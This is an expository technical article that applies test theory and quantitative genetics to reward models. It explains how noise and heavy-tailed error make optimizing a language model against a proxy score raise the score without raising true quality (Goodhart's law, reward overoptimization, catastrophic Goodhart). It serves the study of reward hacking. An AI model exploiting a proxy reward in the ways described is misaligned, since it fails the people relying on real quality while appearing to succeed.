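# The measurement reliability of reward models and how hard they can be optimized

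## What reward models measure, and what reliability means

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to represent how good the answer is. Developers of AI systems use these scores in place of human judgments because tuning a language model requires judging far more answers than people could read. They then raise the scores by training the language model or by selecting among candidate answers. The reward model's score (the proxy score) is different from what developers want to improve (true quality), and optimizing hard for the score can raise it without improving true quality.

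Exam writers have the same problem, because a mark also stands in for something nobody can observe directly. Over more than a century, psychologists and educational researchers have developed test theory, the statistics of measurement error, to deal with it. Its best-known product is the reliability coefficient, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how repeatable a set of scores is. It would be convenient if a developer could compute a reward model's reliability and use it to work out how hard the model can safely be optimized. Whether anything like this can work depends on what a reliability coefficient implies, and reward models differ from exams in a few ways that complicate the comparison.

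### From comparisons to scores

A reward model typically learns from comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that this is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. In their example, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One language model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that it is worth checking a recent source, and the annotator prefers the second answer. The label records this preference but not the reason for it, which could be the correct name, the extra length or the polite caution.

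The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores $r$:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. To fit the model, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the parameters to maximize the probability of the annotators' recorded choices. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer to one prompt changes no probability. The absolute level of a score is therefore arbitrary and can shift from one prompt to another.

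Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the base policy (the language model before any optimization) generates $n$ answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting from the base policy.

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models do the same job as the automatic metrics that researchers have long used to grade machine translations and summaries. Researchers had already tried training models on those older metrics, which counted words shared with a reference text, and the models wrote clumsy sentences that scored very well. Gehrmann also found that under 10% of the citations in the two fields' papers are to papers in the other field.

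### Classical test theory

The oldest version of test theory starts from one equation. An observed score $X$ is the sum of a true score $T$ and an error $E$:

$$X = T + E$$

"True score" is an unfortunate name, because it does not mean the correct score. Lee and Harris, in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2025), define it as the average of the scores that the same test taker would get over repetitions of the measurement. For a reward model, the thing under test is an answer. The error is whatever remains in a particular score after subtracting that average. It follows that the error averages zero for every answer, that it has no correlation with the true score, and that the variances add: $\sigma_X^2 = \sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2$. Reliability is the true scores' share of the total:

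$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2} = 1 - \frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_X^2}$$

Reliability is also the squared correlation between $X$ and $T$, because their covariance is $\sigma_T^2$ and their correlation is therefore $\sigma_T/\sigma_X$. It is also the correlation between two measurements whose errors are unrelated and have equal variance, since the two scores share only $T$. *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective* (2024) presents these two interpretations and the original one as equivalent. The correlation between two measurements is the useful one in practice because $T$ can't be observed, while a second measurement only requires the budget for it.

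The standard error of measurement puts the same information back into the units of the score:

$$\sigma_E = \sigma_X\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

*Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation from the Stanford AIMS Lab, gives an example in which benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90, which most people would call good. The standard error is then about 1.6 points, so two systems less than about 3 points apart may well swap places on a second run.

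Reliability also depends on how much the true scores of the answers vary. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Among answers whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2, reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. Among more similar answers, with a standard deviation of 1, it drops to 0.5, although the instrument hasn't changed. Lee and Harris note that the standard error is much less sensitive to the group being measured. This matters for reward models because best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, so a reliability coefficient computed over answers to thousands of different prompts can be much higher than the one for the answers being compared.

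The theory grew out of a practical complaint. Charles Spearman showed in 1904 that noise in two measurements makes the correlation between them look weaker than it is, and how to undo the damage:

$$\text{corr}(T_X,T_Y) = \frac{\text{corr}(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}}$$

If proxy scores with a reliability of 0.9 correlate at 0.45 with human ratings with a reliability of 0.4, then the true scores correlate at 0.45/√(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.75. Most of the gap between these two correlations is due to noise in the human ratings. The correction is accurate only if the errors in the proxy scores and the human ratings are uncorrelated.

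### The square-root ceiling

Validity here means the correlation between the proxy score and true quality ($Q$ in the algebra). 

Reliability caps validity. Because the error averages zero for every answer, it cannot correlate with any fixed property of the answers, and $Q$ is one. So the covariance of $X$ with $Q$ equals the covariance of $T$ with $Q$, and dividing by the standard deviations gives

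$$\text{corr}(X,Q) = \text{corr}(T,Q)\cdot\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_X} = \text{corr}(T,Q)\cdot\sqrt{\rho} \;\le\; \sqrt{\rho}$$

A reliability of 0.5 therefore allows a validity of at most 0.71, and even a reliability of 0.25 allows one as high as 0.5. Actual validity can be lower than the maximum. If the true scores correlate at 0.6 with true quality, a reliability of 0.5 gives a validity of 0.42, and perfect reliability would raise that only to 0.6.

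The same square root explains why a model can agree with human ratings more closely than two people agree with each other, although researchers often treat human agreement as the upper limit. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) shows this in a simulation where two very noisy raters marked 1,000 essays. Their agreement with each other was only 0.48 (on an index that behaves much like a correlation), but a predictor that output every essay's true score correlated at 0.80 with the average of their marks. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts nearly the same correlation. If one rater has reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ equally good raters has reliability $k\rho/(1+(k-1)\rho)$. This turns 0.48 for one rater into 0.65 for two, and the square root of 0.65 is 0.81.

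### A reliable score can measure the wrong thing

A true score is an average over annotators, whether or not that average reflects quality. If every annotator likes long answers, length contributes to the true score. Lee and Harris make the general point that bias can lower validity but does not lower reliability. They add that where the bias varies from one test taker to another, counting it as part of the true score increases true-score variance and raises the reliability coefficient.

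Removing a shared bias from scores can lower their reliability while raising their validity. In a hypothetical example, true quality contributes a variance of 1, a shared taste for length (unrelated to quality) contributes another 1, and random error contributes 0.5. Reliability is 2/2.5, or 0.8, and validity, the correlation between scores and true quality, is 0.63. Without the taste for length, reliability falls to 0.67 and validity rises to 0.82. A developer who tracked only reliability would conclude that the scores had got worse.

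Errors like these, which repeat across raters, judges or training runs, are systematic, so collecting more ratings doesn't average them away. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of an AI judge that favours whichever answer comes first. Such a judge can be perfectly consistent, and a second judge with the same bias will agree with it. The remedy is to show each pair of answers in both orders. The verdicts then contradict each other, and the bias, which had been counted unnoticed as part of the true score, is counted as error. The judge hasn't changed, but repeating the measurement now includes reversing the order of the answers.

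### What it means to measure again

A trained reward model returns the same score each time it is given the same prompt and answer. Its reliability, taken literally, is therefore 1, but that number clearly doesn't describe how far to trust the model.

The way out is that running the same file again isn't an interesting repetition. Lee and Harris stress that there is no universally right definition of one. The investigator has to decide which conditions could have been different, and the answer depends on what the scores are for. For a reward model, other annotators could have labelled the data, the same annotators could have labelled other pairs, or the training run could have started from other random numbers. Each choice moves the line between error and true score:

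| What the repetition changes | What counts as error | What stays hidden in the true score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same model, same answer) | Nothing | Everything |
| Fine-tuning run | Randomness in fine-tuning | Label mistakes, annotators' tastes, quirks of the pretrained model |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Randomness in both | Label mistakes, annotators' tastes |
| Annotators, labels and both runs | All of that, plus label mistakes and differences between annotators | Tastes that all the annotators share |

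(Test theorists call each such condition a facet, and can estimate how much of the error comes from each.)

Researchers have tried several of these repetitions, mostly those that need few resources. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten small scoring layers on top of one shared language model, so only the last step differs. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) gives each copy a new random final layer and trains the whole network on a random half or so of the comparisons. This captures some of the variation due to which comparisons happened to be in the data, though the annotators are the same people.

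Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. On a scale from 1 to 20, the scores for a single answer typically had a standard deviation of about 2 across the ten models. Much of this disagreement is about the arbitrary level mentioned earlier. For chat prompts, the variance averaged 4.2 for a single score and 2.4 for the difference between two answers to the same prompt. If the errors on the two answers had been unrelated, the second figure would have been about twice the first. For reasoning prompts, the corresponding variances were 4.7 and 0.09, which means the ten models disagreed about the level and hardly at all about the gap. Selection uses only the gap, so the single-score variances are of little use for judging it. Calculating reliability also requires comparing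 the variance of the gap with how much the answers really differ.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the most thorough repetition in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models from scratch, identical except for the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, which produced 25 reward models for each task and model size. The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, with standard deviations of roughly one percentage point or less. Yet on summarization and on helpfulness, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. This disagreement rate is not a reliability coefficient, since two good scorers can easily differ over which of several close candidates is best. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more and overrated the same answers. A study that repeats only the fine-tuning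 will therefore overestimate reliability, because it counts errors specific to the pretrained model as true score. Some errors, such as overrating formulaic answers, appeared in all the models, so averaging their scores would not remove them.

The square-root ceiling describes the training procedure over many runs, so it isn't a guarantee about any particular reward model. A single model has one fixed set of errors. If those errors happen to line up with true quality, the model's validity can exceed the ceiling, though no one should rely on this.

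Individual labels can be unreliable while the trained model's scores are reliable, and vice versa. A reward model pools many labels, so annotators' independent errors largely cancel. Uto makes the equivalent argument for essays, where a model fitted to noisy marks by least squares estimates the average mark. But even flawless labels don't help much with answers unlike any in the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models' scores for a language model's answers agreed less and less as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak.

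Test accuracy mixes the reward model's errors with noise in the labels. Suppose annotators pick the better of two answers 75% of the time, which in the Bradley–Terry model is a reward gap of 1.1 points. A reward model that got every gap exactly right would still match only 75% of the labels, so 70% accuracy might reflect a poor model or just noisy labels.

### Optimization pressure and Goodhart's law

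So far nothing has pushed on the scores. Optimization pressure is how far selection or training moves the outputs from the base policy, and the usual yardstick is the KL divergence: the average, over the optimized outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each has become. For best-of-n it has a neat formula. Rank every possible answer by proxy score and let $u$ be the share of base-policy answers that rank below it. For a random answer $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of $n$ it has density $nu^{n-1}$. The average logarithm of that density is $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$, and $\mathbb{E}[\log u]$ works out to $-1/n$, so

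$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The divergence is 0.19 for $n=2$, 1.84 for $n=16$ and 5.91 for $n=1000$. It grows slowly, roughly tripling as the number of samples rises from 16 to 1000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, often quoted as exact, is an upper bound. With only two possible answers, equally likely, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, however large $n$ gets. The formula is nearly exact when $n$ is not too large and every possible answer is very unlikely, as with long texts.

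Notice that the quality of the scores appears nowhere in it. Selection on some irrelevant feature moves the outputs just as far as selection on true quality would. KL divergence measures the push and is silent on the direction. (Chi-squared divergence, an alternative that penalizes formerly rare outputs more heavily, has the same limitation.)

Overoptimization is the range in which the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls, which experiments with a simulated true reward can trace directly. People also use the word when true quality merely stops improving. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish the two cases in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), calling it the weak form of Goodhart's law when further optimization is useless and the strong form when it is harmful.

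Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this can happen. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for noise, so the top scorers are partly good and partly lucky. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches outputs so unusual that the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Causal Goodhart comes from acting on something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals that games the proxy.

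Of the four kinds, classical test theory describes only the regressional one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat, since someone who knows how noisy a score is can discount it accordingly. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate, because a reliability coefficient computed on ordinary outputs carries no information about outputs that were very rare before optimization.

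## Theory: with independent, normally distributed error, reliability sets the rate of gain

Regressional Goodhart is also the kind that a few lines of algebra can describe exactly, given two assumptions. Errors, which are uncorrelated with true scores by definition, must also be independent of them, and both errors and true scores must follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). We can also suppose for now that the true score equals true quality, so that random error is the only flaw in the proxy score. This is about the best case developers could hope for, and even here there might be a point beyond which optimization does harm.

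### A high score is partly luck

Measure all scores from the average for the prompt, so that $T$, $E$ and $X$ average zero, and take an answer with proxy score $x$. For its true score to be $t$, the error must have been $x-t$. The probability of this combination is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2\sigma_T^2}\right)\cdot\exp\left(-\frac{(x-t)^2}{2\sigma_E^2}\right)$$

The first factor favours true scores near the average, because most answers are ordinary, and the other favours true scores near $x$, because most errors are small. Multiplying them out gives another normal distribution in $t$. Its variance is $\sigma_T^2(1-\rho)$ and its centre is

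$$\mathbb{E}[T\mid X=x] = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}\,x = \rho x$$

Suppose the scores for answers to a prompt have a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 2 and a reliability of 0.5. An answer that scores 14 has an expected true score of 12. Its true score could vary around 12 with a standard deviation of 1, so the chance that it is 14 or more is only about 2%.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* proves the same identity for a proxy reward that equals the real reward plus independent noise. The ratio of variances in that identity is the reliability coefficient. The paper also proves that the identity holds approximately for noise that isn't normal but stays within narrow bounds. For other kinds of noise, $\rho$ is still the slope of the best straight-line prediction of $T$ from $X$, but the average of $T$ at a given $X$ may not lie on that line.

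To discount a score for its noise, we therefore multiply the answer's lead over the average by the reliability, $\rho$. This makes the forecast more accurate but usually doesn't change which answer is chosen, because shrinking every lead by the same factor keeps the answers in the same order. The choice can change only if some answers have more reliable scores than others. For example, a lead of 3 points with a reliability of 0.3 shrinks to 0.9, which is less than the 1.6 left from a lead of 2 points with a reliability of 0.8.

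### What best-of-n gains

Dividing the $n$ proxy scores by their standard deviation turns them into $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Call the expected value of the largest draw $m_n$. The winner's proxy score is then, on average, $\sigma_X m_n$ above the prompt's average. Multiplying by $\rho$ gives its expected true score, and since $\sigma_X = \sigma_T/\sqrt{\rho}$,

$$\mathbb{E}[T_{\text{winner}}] = \rho\,\sigma_X\,m_n = \sqrt{\rho}\;\sigma_T\,m_n$$

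The multiplication is valid because the candidates are independent. Once we know an answer's measured score, learning that it beat the others adds no information about its true score.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves this formula with a correlation in place of $\sqrt{\rho}$. It also shows that $m_n$ never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, so $m_n$ grows very slowly. Calculating $m_n$ exactly requires a numerical integral, but *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives an approximation that amounts to $m_n \approx \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{n-0.375}{n+0.25}\right)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentile into standard deviations. This approximation is within half a percent of the exact value for the three larger values of $n$ below.

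Expected gain over the average answer, in standard deviations of the true score:

| Reliability | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 1.37 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.25 | 1.77 | 2.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.58 | 2.24 | 2.90 |
| 1 (no error) | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The gain from sampling more answers diminishes quickly. At a reliability of 0.5, going from 4 answers to 16 adds 0.52 standard deviations. Going from 16 to 100 adds the same amount, and so does going from 100 to 1,000. Better measurement can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. A score with a reliability of 0.8 gains nearly as much from 100 answers as one with a reliability of 0.5 gains from 1,000.

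*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small AI judges score the same answers 50 times. The intraclass correlation, a form of reliability coefficient, was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Those figures include only the judges' own randomness as error, and they pool 29 questions, so they may overstate reliability within a single prompt.

### No turning point

Adding a candidate can't lower the maximum of a set, so $m_n$ rises with every extra answer, and the expected true score rises with it. True quality never falls in this model, however hard anyone selects. (This is a statement about averages. At a reliability of 0.5, the winner of a best-of-16 still has roughly a 6% chance of being worse than an average answer.)

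What does grow is disappointment. The winner's proxy score promises a gain of $\sigma_X m_n$, selection delivers $\rho$ times that, and the shortfall is

$$(1-\rho)\,\sigma_X\,m_n$$

At a reliability of 0.5, best-of-4 sampling raises the proxy score by 1.46 standard deviations of the true score, and raises the true score by 0.73. Best-of-1,000 raises them by 4.58 and 2.29. The true gain is half the proxy gain in both cases, but the gap between them triples. A widening gap between proxy score and true quality is therefore no evidence of overoptimization, because ordinary noise produces one while quality is still improving.

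Dropping the assumption that the true score is true quality changes surprisingly little. If $Q$ and $X$ are jointly normal, the expected gain in true quality is

$$\text{corr}(T,Q)\cdot\sqrt{\rho}\cdot m_n\,\sigma_Q$$

Breeders use the same rule for traits they improve indirectly. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* computes the response in a related trait by multiplying the direct response by the genetic correlation between the two traits. With a correlation of 0.6 between true score and true quality, best-of-16 at a reliability of 0.5 gains 0.75 standard deviations of quality instead of 1.25. With a negative correlation, quality would fall from the first step. In both cases the change in quality is a constant times $m_n$, so it never reverses direction.

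So in the normal model, no value of the reliability coefficient or of validity marks a safe amount of optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports real curves that rise and then fall, so at least one of the normal model's assumptions fails in those cases.

### The breeder's equation

None of this mathematics is new. Plant and animal breeders select on noisy measurements of a hidden quantity, and they predict the result with the breeder's equation:

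$$R = h^2 S$$

$S$ is how far the selected parents exceed the average on the measured trait. Heritability, $h^2$, is the share of the trait's variance that comes from additive genetic differences, and $R$ is how much the next generation improves. For reward models, reliability corresponds to heritability, the winner's lead in proxy score corresponds to $S$, and the gain in true score corresponds to $R$.

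*Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* uses the equation to list what a breeder can change. Running more trials of each plant raises the accuracy, while testing more plants makes the selection stricter. Developers with a fixed scoring budget face the same trade-off. With 64 calls to an AI judge that has a reliability of 0.3 per call and independent errors, scoring 64 answers once each and keeping the top-scoring one gains 1.28 standard deviations. By the Spearman–Brown formula, scoring 32 answers twice each and averaging the scores gains 1.41, scoring 16 answers four times gains 1.40, and scoring 8 answers eight times gains 1.25.

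Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, applied the equation to language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. Here the noise comes from the choice of questions. Hu and Tang also scored every version on several hundred held-out questions per task, so they could compare measured gains with real ones. Across nine settings, the equation's prediction of the share of the measured gain that was real missed the observed share by 0.064 on average. The error fell to 0.034 when they replaced the normal distribution of true effects with the observed one, which included occasional disastrous rewrites. With 16 test questions, the winner's real lead over the other candidates was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead.

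The claim that quality never falls does not always hold for their loops. Best-of-n beats the average candidate, but a loop compares candidates with the version it already has, and after the first round only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements. A rewrite that lowers accuracy by one standard deviation of the noise still looks like an improvement 16% of the time, and a loop that accepts any positive measured gain will take it. If all the candidates are equally harmful, quality drifts down while every accepted change appears to be an improvement, and drawing more candidates per round makes this worse. A stricter acceptance threshold would prevent the loss, because the loss comes from applying such a lenient rule to bad candidates. In practice the damage was small. On a task of classifying bank customers' questions, the measured gain was 12.5 points in loops with 16 test questions, while held-out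 accuracy changed by −0.6, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### The same rate under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, too, shifts probability from some outputs to others. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive what this does to the average of any trait that is a fixed property of the outputs. Let $\omega$ be the factor by which a training step multiplies an output's probability. The new average of a trait $s$ is $\mathbb{E}[\omega s]$, taken over the old outputs, and $\omega$ averages 1 because probabilities must still sum to 1. The change is therefore

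$$\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[s] = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Biologists call this the Price equation, and it does not require normal distributions. Let the trait be the true score, and suppose that $\omega$ depends on an output only through its proxy score. Since $\mathbb{E}[T\mid X]=\rho X$, the covariance of $\omega$ with $T$ is $\rho$ times its covariance with $X$. Each one-point gain in mean proxy score therefore raises the mean true score by $\rho$ points, as in best-of-n.

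The rate per unit of KL divergence also follows. An ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{bX}$, where a weaker penalty means a larger $b$. Applied to normally distributed scores, this moves the average proxy score up by $b\sigma_X^2$ at a divergence of $b^2\sigma_X^2/2$. Eliminating $b$ and multiplying by $\rho$ gives

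$$\text{gain in true score} = \sqrt{\rho}\;\sigma_T\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$$

Best-of-n comes close to this ideal. Dividing $m_n$ by the square root of best-of-n's KL divergence gives 1.29 at $n=4$ and 1.33 at $n=1000$, compared with $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ for the ideal. For both methods, the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence, and reliability only changes how steeply it grows.

Real training is more complicated, because adjusting a network's parameters to favour one output also changes the probability of similar outputs. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correctness. The covariances, summed over training, closely matched the measured change in how readily the model followed wrong suggestions. This is good evidence that the covariance can be estimated from samples, but it doesn't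 test whether $\omega$ depends only on the score, as the factor $\rho$ requires.

### From pairwise accuracy to correlation

Developers publish a reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher, but rarely its reliability coefficient. In the normal model, accuracy and correlation can each be calculated from the other.

Take two independent answers to the same prompt. Let $U$ be the difference in their true quality and $W$ the difference in their proxy scores. Subtracting doubles both variances and the covariance, so $U$ and $W$ have the same correlation, $c$, as quality and score do. After rescaling, picture the two differences as a random point on a plane, equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The points with $U>0$ fill one half of the plane. Those with $W>0$ fill another half, turned by an angle whose cosine is $c$. The score picks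 the wrong answer when the point falls in one half but not in the other, which happens with probability $\arccos(c)/\pi$. The accuracy is one minus this, so

$$p = \frac12+\frac{\arcsin c}{\pi}, \qquad c = \sin\left(\pi\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\right)$$

Baker (2026), in *Psychometric Tests*, derives the result in terms of reliability, with $\sqrt{\rho}$ in place of $c$. Reliabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 correspond to ordering 68%, 75% and 85% of pairs correctly.

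A less accurate judge can need many more candidates to achieve the same gain. Lee and colleagues studied AI agents that write machine-learning programs, where a judge must predict which of two programs will perform better without running them. In earlier work, a general-purpose language model was right 61.5% of the time. Lee and colleagues trained their own judge on 5,000 pairs of programs with known results, and it reached 79.4% on a different test set. By the formula, these accuracies correspond to correlations of 0.35 and 0.80. With 8 candidates, the expected maximum is 1.42, so the better judge gains $0.80 \times 1.42$, or 1.14 standard deviations. To match it, the weaker judge needs an expected maximum 2.26 times as large, which takes 907 candidates.

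Lee and colleagues present this as an illustration. Real program scores have an upper limit, whereas a normal distribution has none, and the choices of a judge that only compares pairs may not imply a consistent score for each program. Whether the extra candidates are worth generating also depends on how much compute they take.

Noise in the test labels also distorts the conversion, because the formula requires agreement with true quality. Baker gives the chance that two noisy measurements of the same true score agree on a pair as $\frac12+\arcsin(\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2})/\pi$. A reward model with a reliability of 0.8, tested against labels with a reliability of 0.4, would agree with 69% of the labels, although it orders 85% of pairs correctly. Converting the 69% directly gives a correlation of 0.57, but the true correlation is 0.89.

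### Reliability falls as outputs become more alike

Reliability depends on how much the answers differ, so optimization can change it. The breeder's equation has the same limitation. It strictly applies only to a single population with a single correlation between measured and true values, according to *Optimizing selection based on BLUPs or BLUEs in multiple sets of genotypes*.

Suppose the true-score variance shrinks to a fraction $k$ of its old value while the error variance stays the same. The new reliability is

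$$\rho' = \frac{k\sigma_T^2}{k\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2} = \frac{k\rho}{k\rho+1-\rho}$$

If the true-score variance halves and the error variance stays the same, a reliability of 0.50 falls to 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. Test theorists call this range restriction. It reduces the gain from selection because the candidates differ less in quality and the score is worse at identifying the better ones. If true scores and errors both started with a standard deviation of 1 point, the gain per unit of $m_n$ drops from 0.71 points to 0.41. Best-of-100 then gains 1.02 points, about what best-of-8 gained before.

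Selection alone can cause this narrowing. At a reliability of 0.5, the answers chosen by repeated best-of-4 selection on the same prompt have about 25% less true-score variance than the original answers. If a developer trained the language model to imitate the chosen answers and then scored its outputs with fresh errors of the same size, reliability would fall to 0.43. The ideal form of reinforcement learning described above is an exception because it shifts a normal distribution without narrowing it.

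Range effects can be large in real data. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that the same AI judge correlated with reference labels at 0.47 on broadly similar answers and at 0.82 when the set also included deliberately bad ones. The 0.47 figure is the better guide to the judge's accuracy on a policy that has already stopped giving bad answers.

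Collecting new labels on the optimized outputs helps less when those outputs are close in quality, because annotators also find close calls harder. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, calculate how often annotators pick the better of two answers when quality is normally distributed. In their model, accuracy depends only on the annotators' skill multiplied by the spread in quality. In one example, annotators label 72.5% of pairs correctly, and halving the variance in quality reduces this to 67.5%.

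At the extreme, the remaining answers are equally good and every difference in score is error. In an example from *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), a language model gave two answers to a question, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which mean the same thing but scored 7.72 and 7.47. A method that trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers treated the pair as a real preference and pushed the scores further apart.

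How quickly this happens depends on whether the error variance stays constant. It could shrink too, if similar answers attract similar errors, or grow as outputs become less like the training data. The theory doesn't determine which, so the only way to know is to measure again on the current outputs. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did so during reinforcement learning, using an answer key to check 25,600 answers per run. The reward was a stated probability that an answer is correct. Its average never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and its calibration error (the typical gap between stated probability and actual success rate) was 0.074, about half that of a more conventional judge. But a score can be accurate on average and still fail to distinguish the remaining answers from one another, and in some groups of answers neither this reward nor the conventional judge's gave the policy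 much usable signal.

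## Theory: which kinds of error make true quality fall

In the normal model, true quality never rises and then falls, so a turning point requires at least one of the model's assumptions to be false. The model assumes that large errors are extremely rare, that errors are as large for good answers as for bad ones, and that no small group of outputs breaks the pattern of the rest. If any of these is false, true quality can rise and then fall even when reliability is unchanged.

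### How quickly large errors become rare

An error distribution is light-tailed if the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks at least exponentially fast as $x$ grows, as it does for a normal distribution. It is heavy-tailed if that chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as it does for a lognormal distribution or a Student's t distribution (a bell curve with fatter tails than the normal).

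An answer that scores 10 points above average might be somewhat good, with a quality of 1 and an error of 9, or average, with an error of 10. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times less likely than an error of 9, so the score is strong evidence of quality. If the density of errors instead falls as $1/x^4$, roughly as in a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, an error of 10 is only 1.5 times less likely than an error of 9. An error of 100 is only 1.04 times less likely than an error of 99, so more extreme scores provide less evidence about quality.

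*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives what happens to best-of-n as $n$ grows, assuming that error is independent of true quality and that true quality has an upper limit. With normal error, the winner's expected quality climbs towards that limit. With Laplace error, whose exactly exponential tails make each extra point of error less likely by a constant factor, expected quality levels off below that limit. With heavy-tailed error, it returns to the base policy's average, so if selection improved quality at any $n$, some finite $n$ is best.

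Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had proved similar results for a policy that keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold. They also simulated best-of-n for $n$ up to 65,536. For every error distribution, the standard deviation was 2 for true quality and 1 for error, which is a reliability of 0.8. True quality kept rising when the error was normal, but peaked and then declined when it was t-distributed or lognormal. The peak came at an $n$ of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of six cases.

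### Very high scores at almost no KL divergence

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning is meant to keep the policy close to outputs that the reward model can score reliably. The main theorem of Kwa and colleagues shows that this protection can fail. If proxy scores under the base policy are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy reaches the target within that divergence.

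The proof constructs the policy. Choose a very high threshold $t$ and make outputs that score above it more common, so that they appear with probability $c/t$. They add at least about $c$ points to the average score. If $\bar F(t)$ is the chance that the base policy exceeds the threshold, the KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$$

For a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the required KL divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. Suppose one output in $x^3$ scores above $x$, so that only one in a trillion scores above 10,000. A policy that produces such outputs once in 1,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, raises the average score by 15 points at a KL divergence of 0.02, about a tenth that of best-of-2. If the chance of exceeding $x$ were $e^{-x}$ instead, producing outputs above 10,000 equally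 often would require a KL divergence of about 10.

The policy has hardly changed, since 999 of its 1,000 outputs are what the base policy would have produced. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality is light-tailed, its average must then stay close to the base policy's. They call this result "catastrophic Goodhart", though the theorem is about true quality failing to improve, not about it falling.

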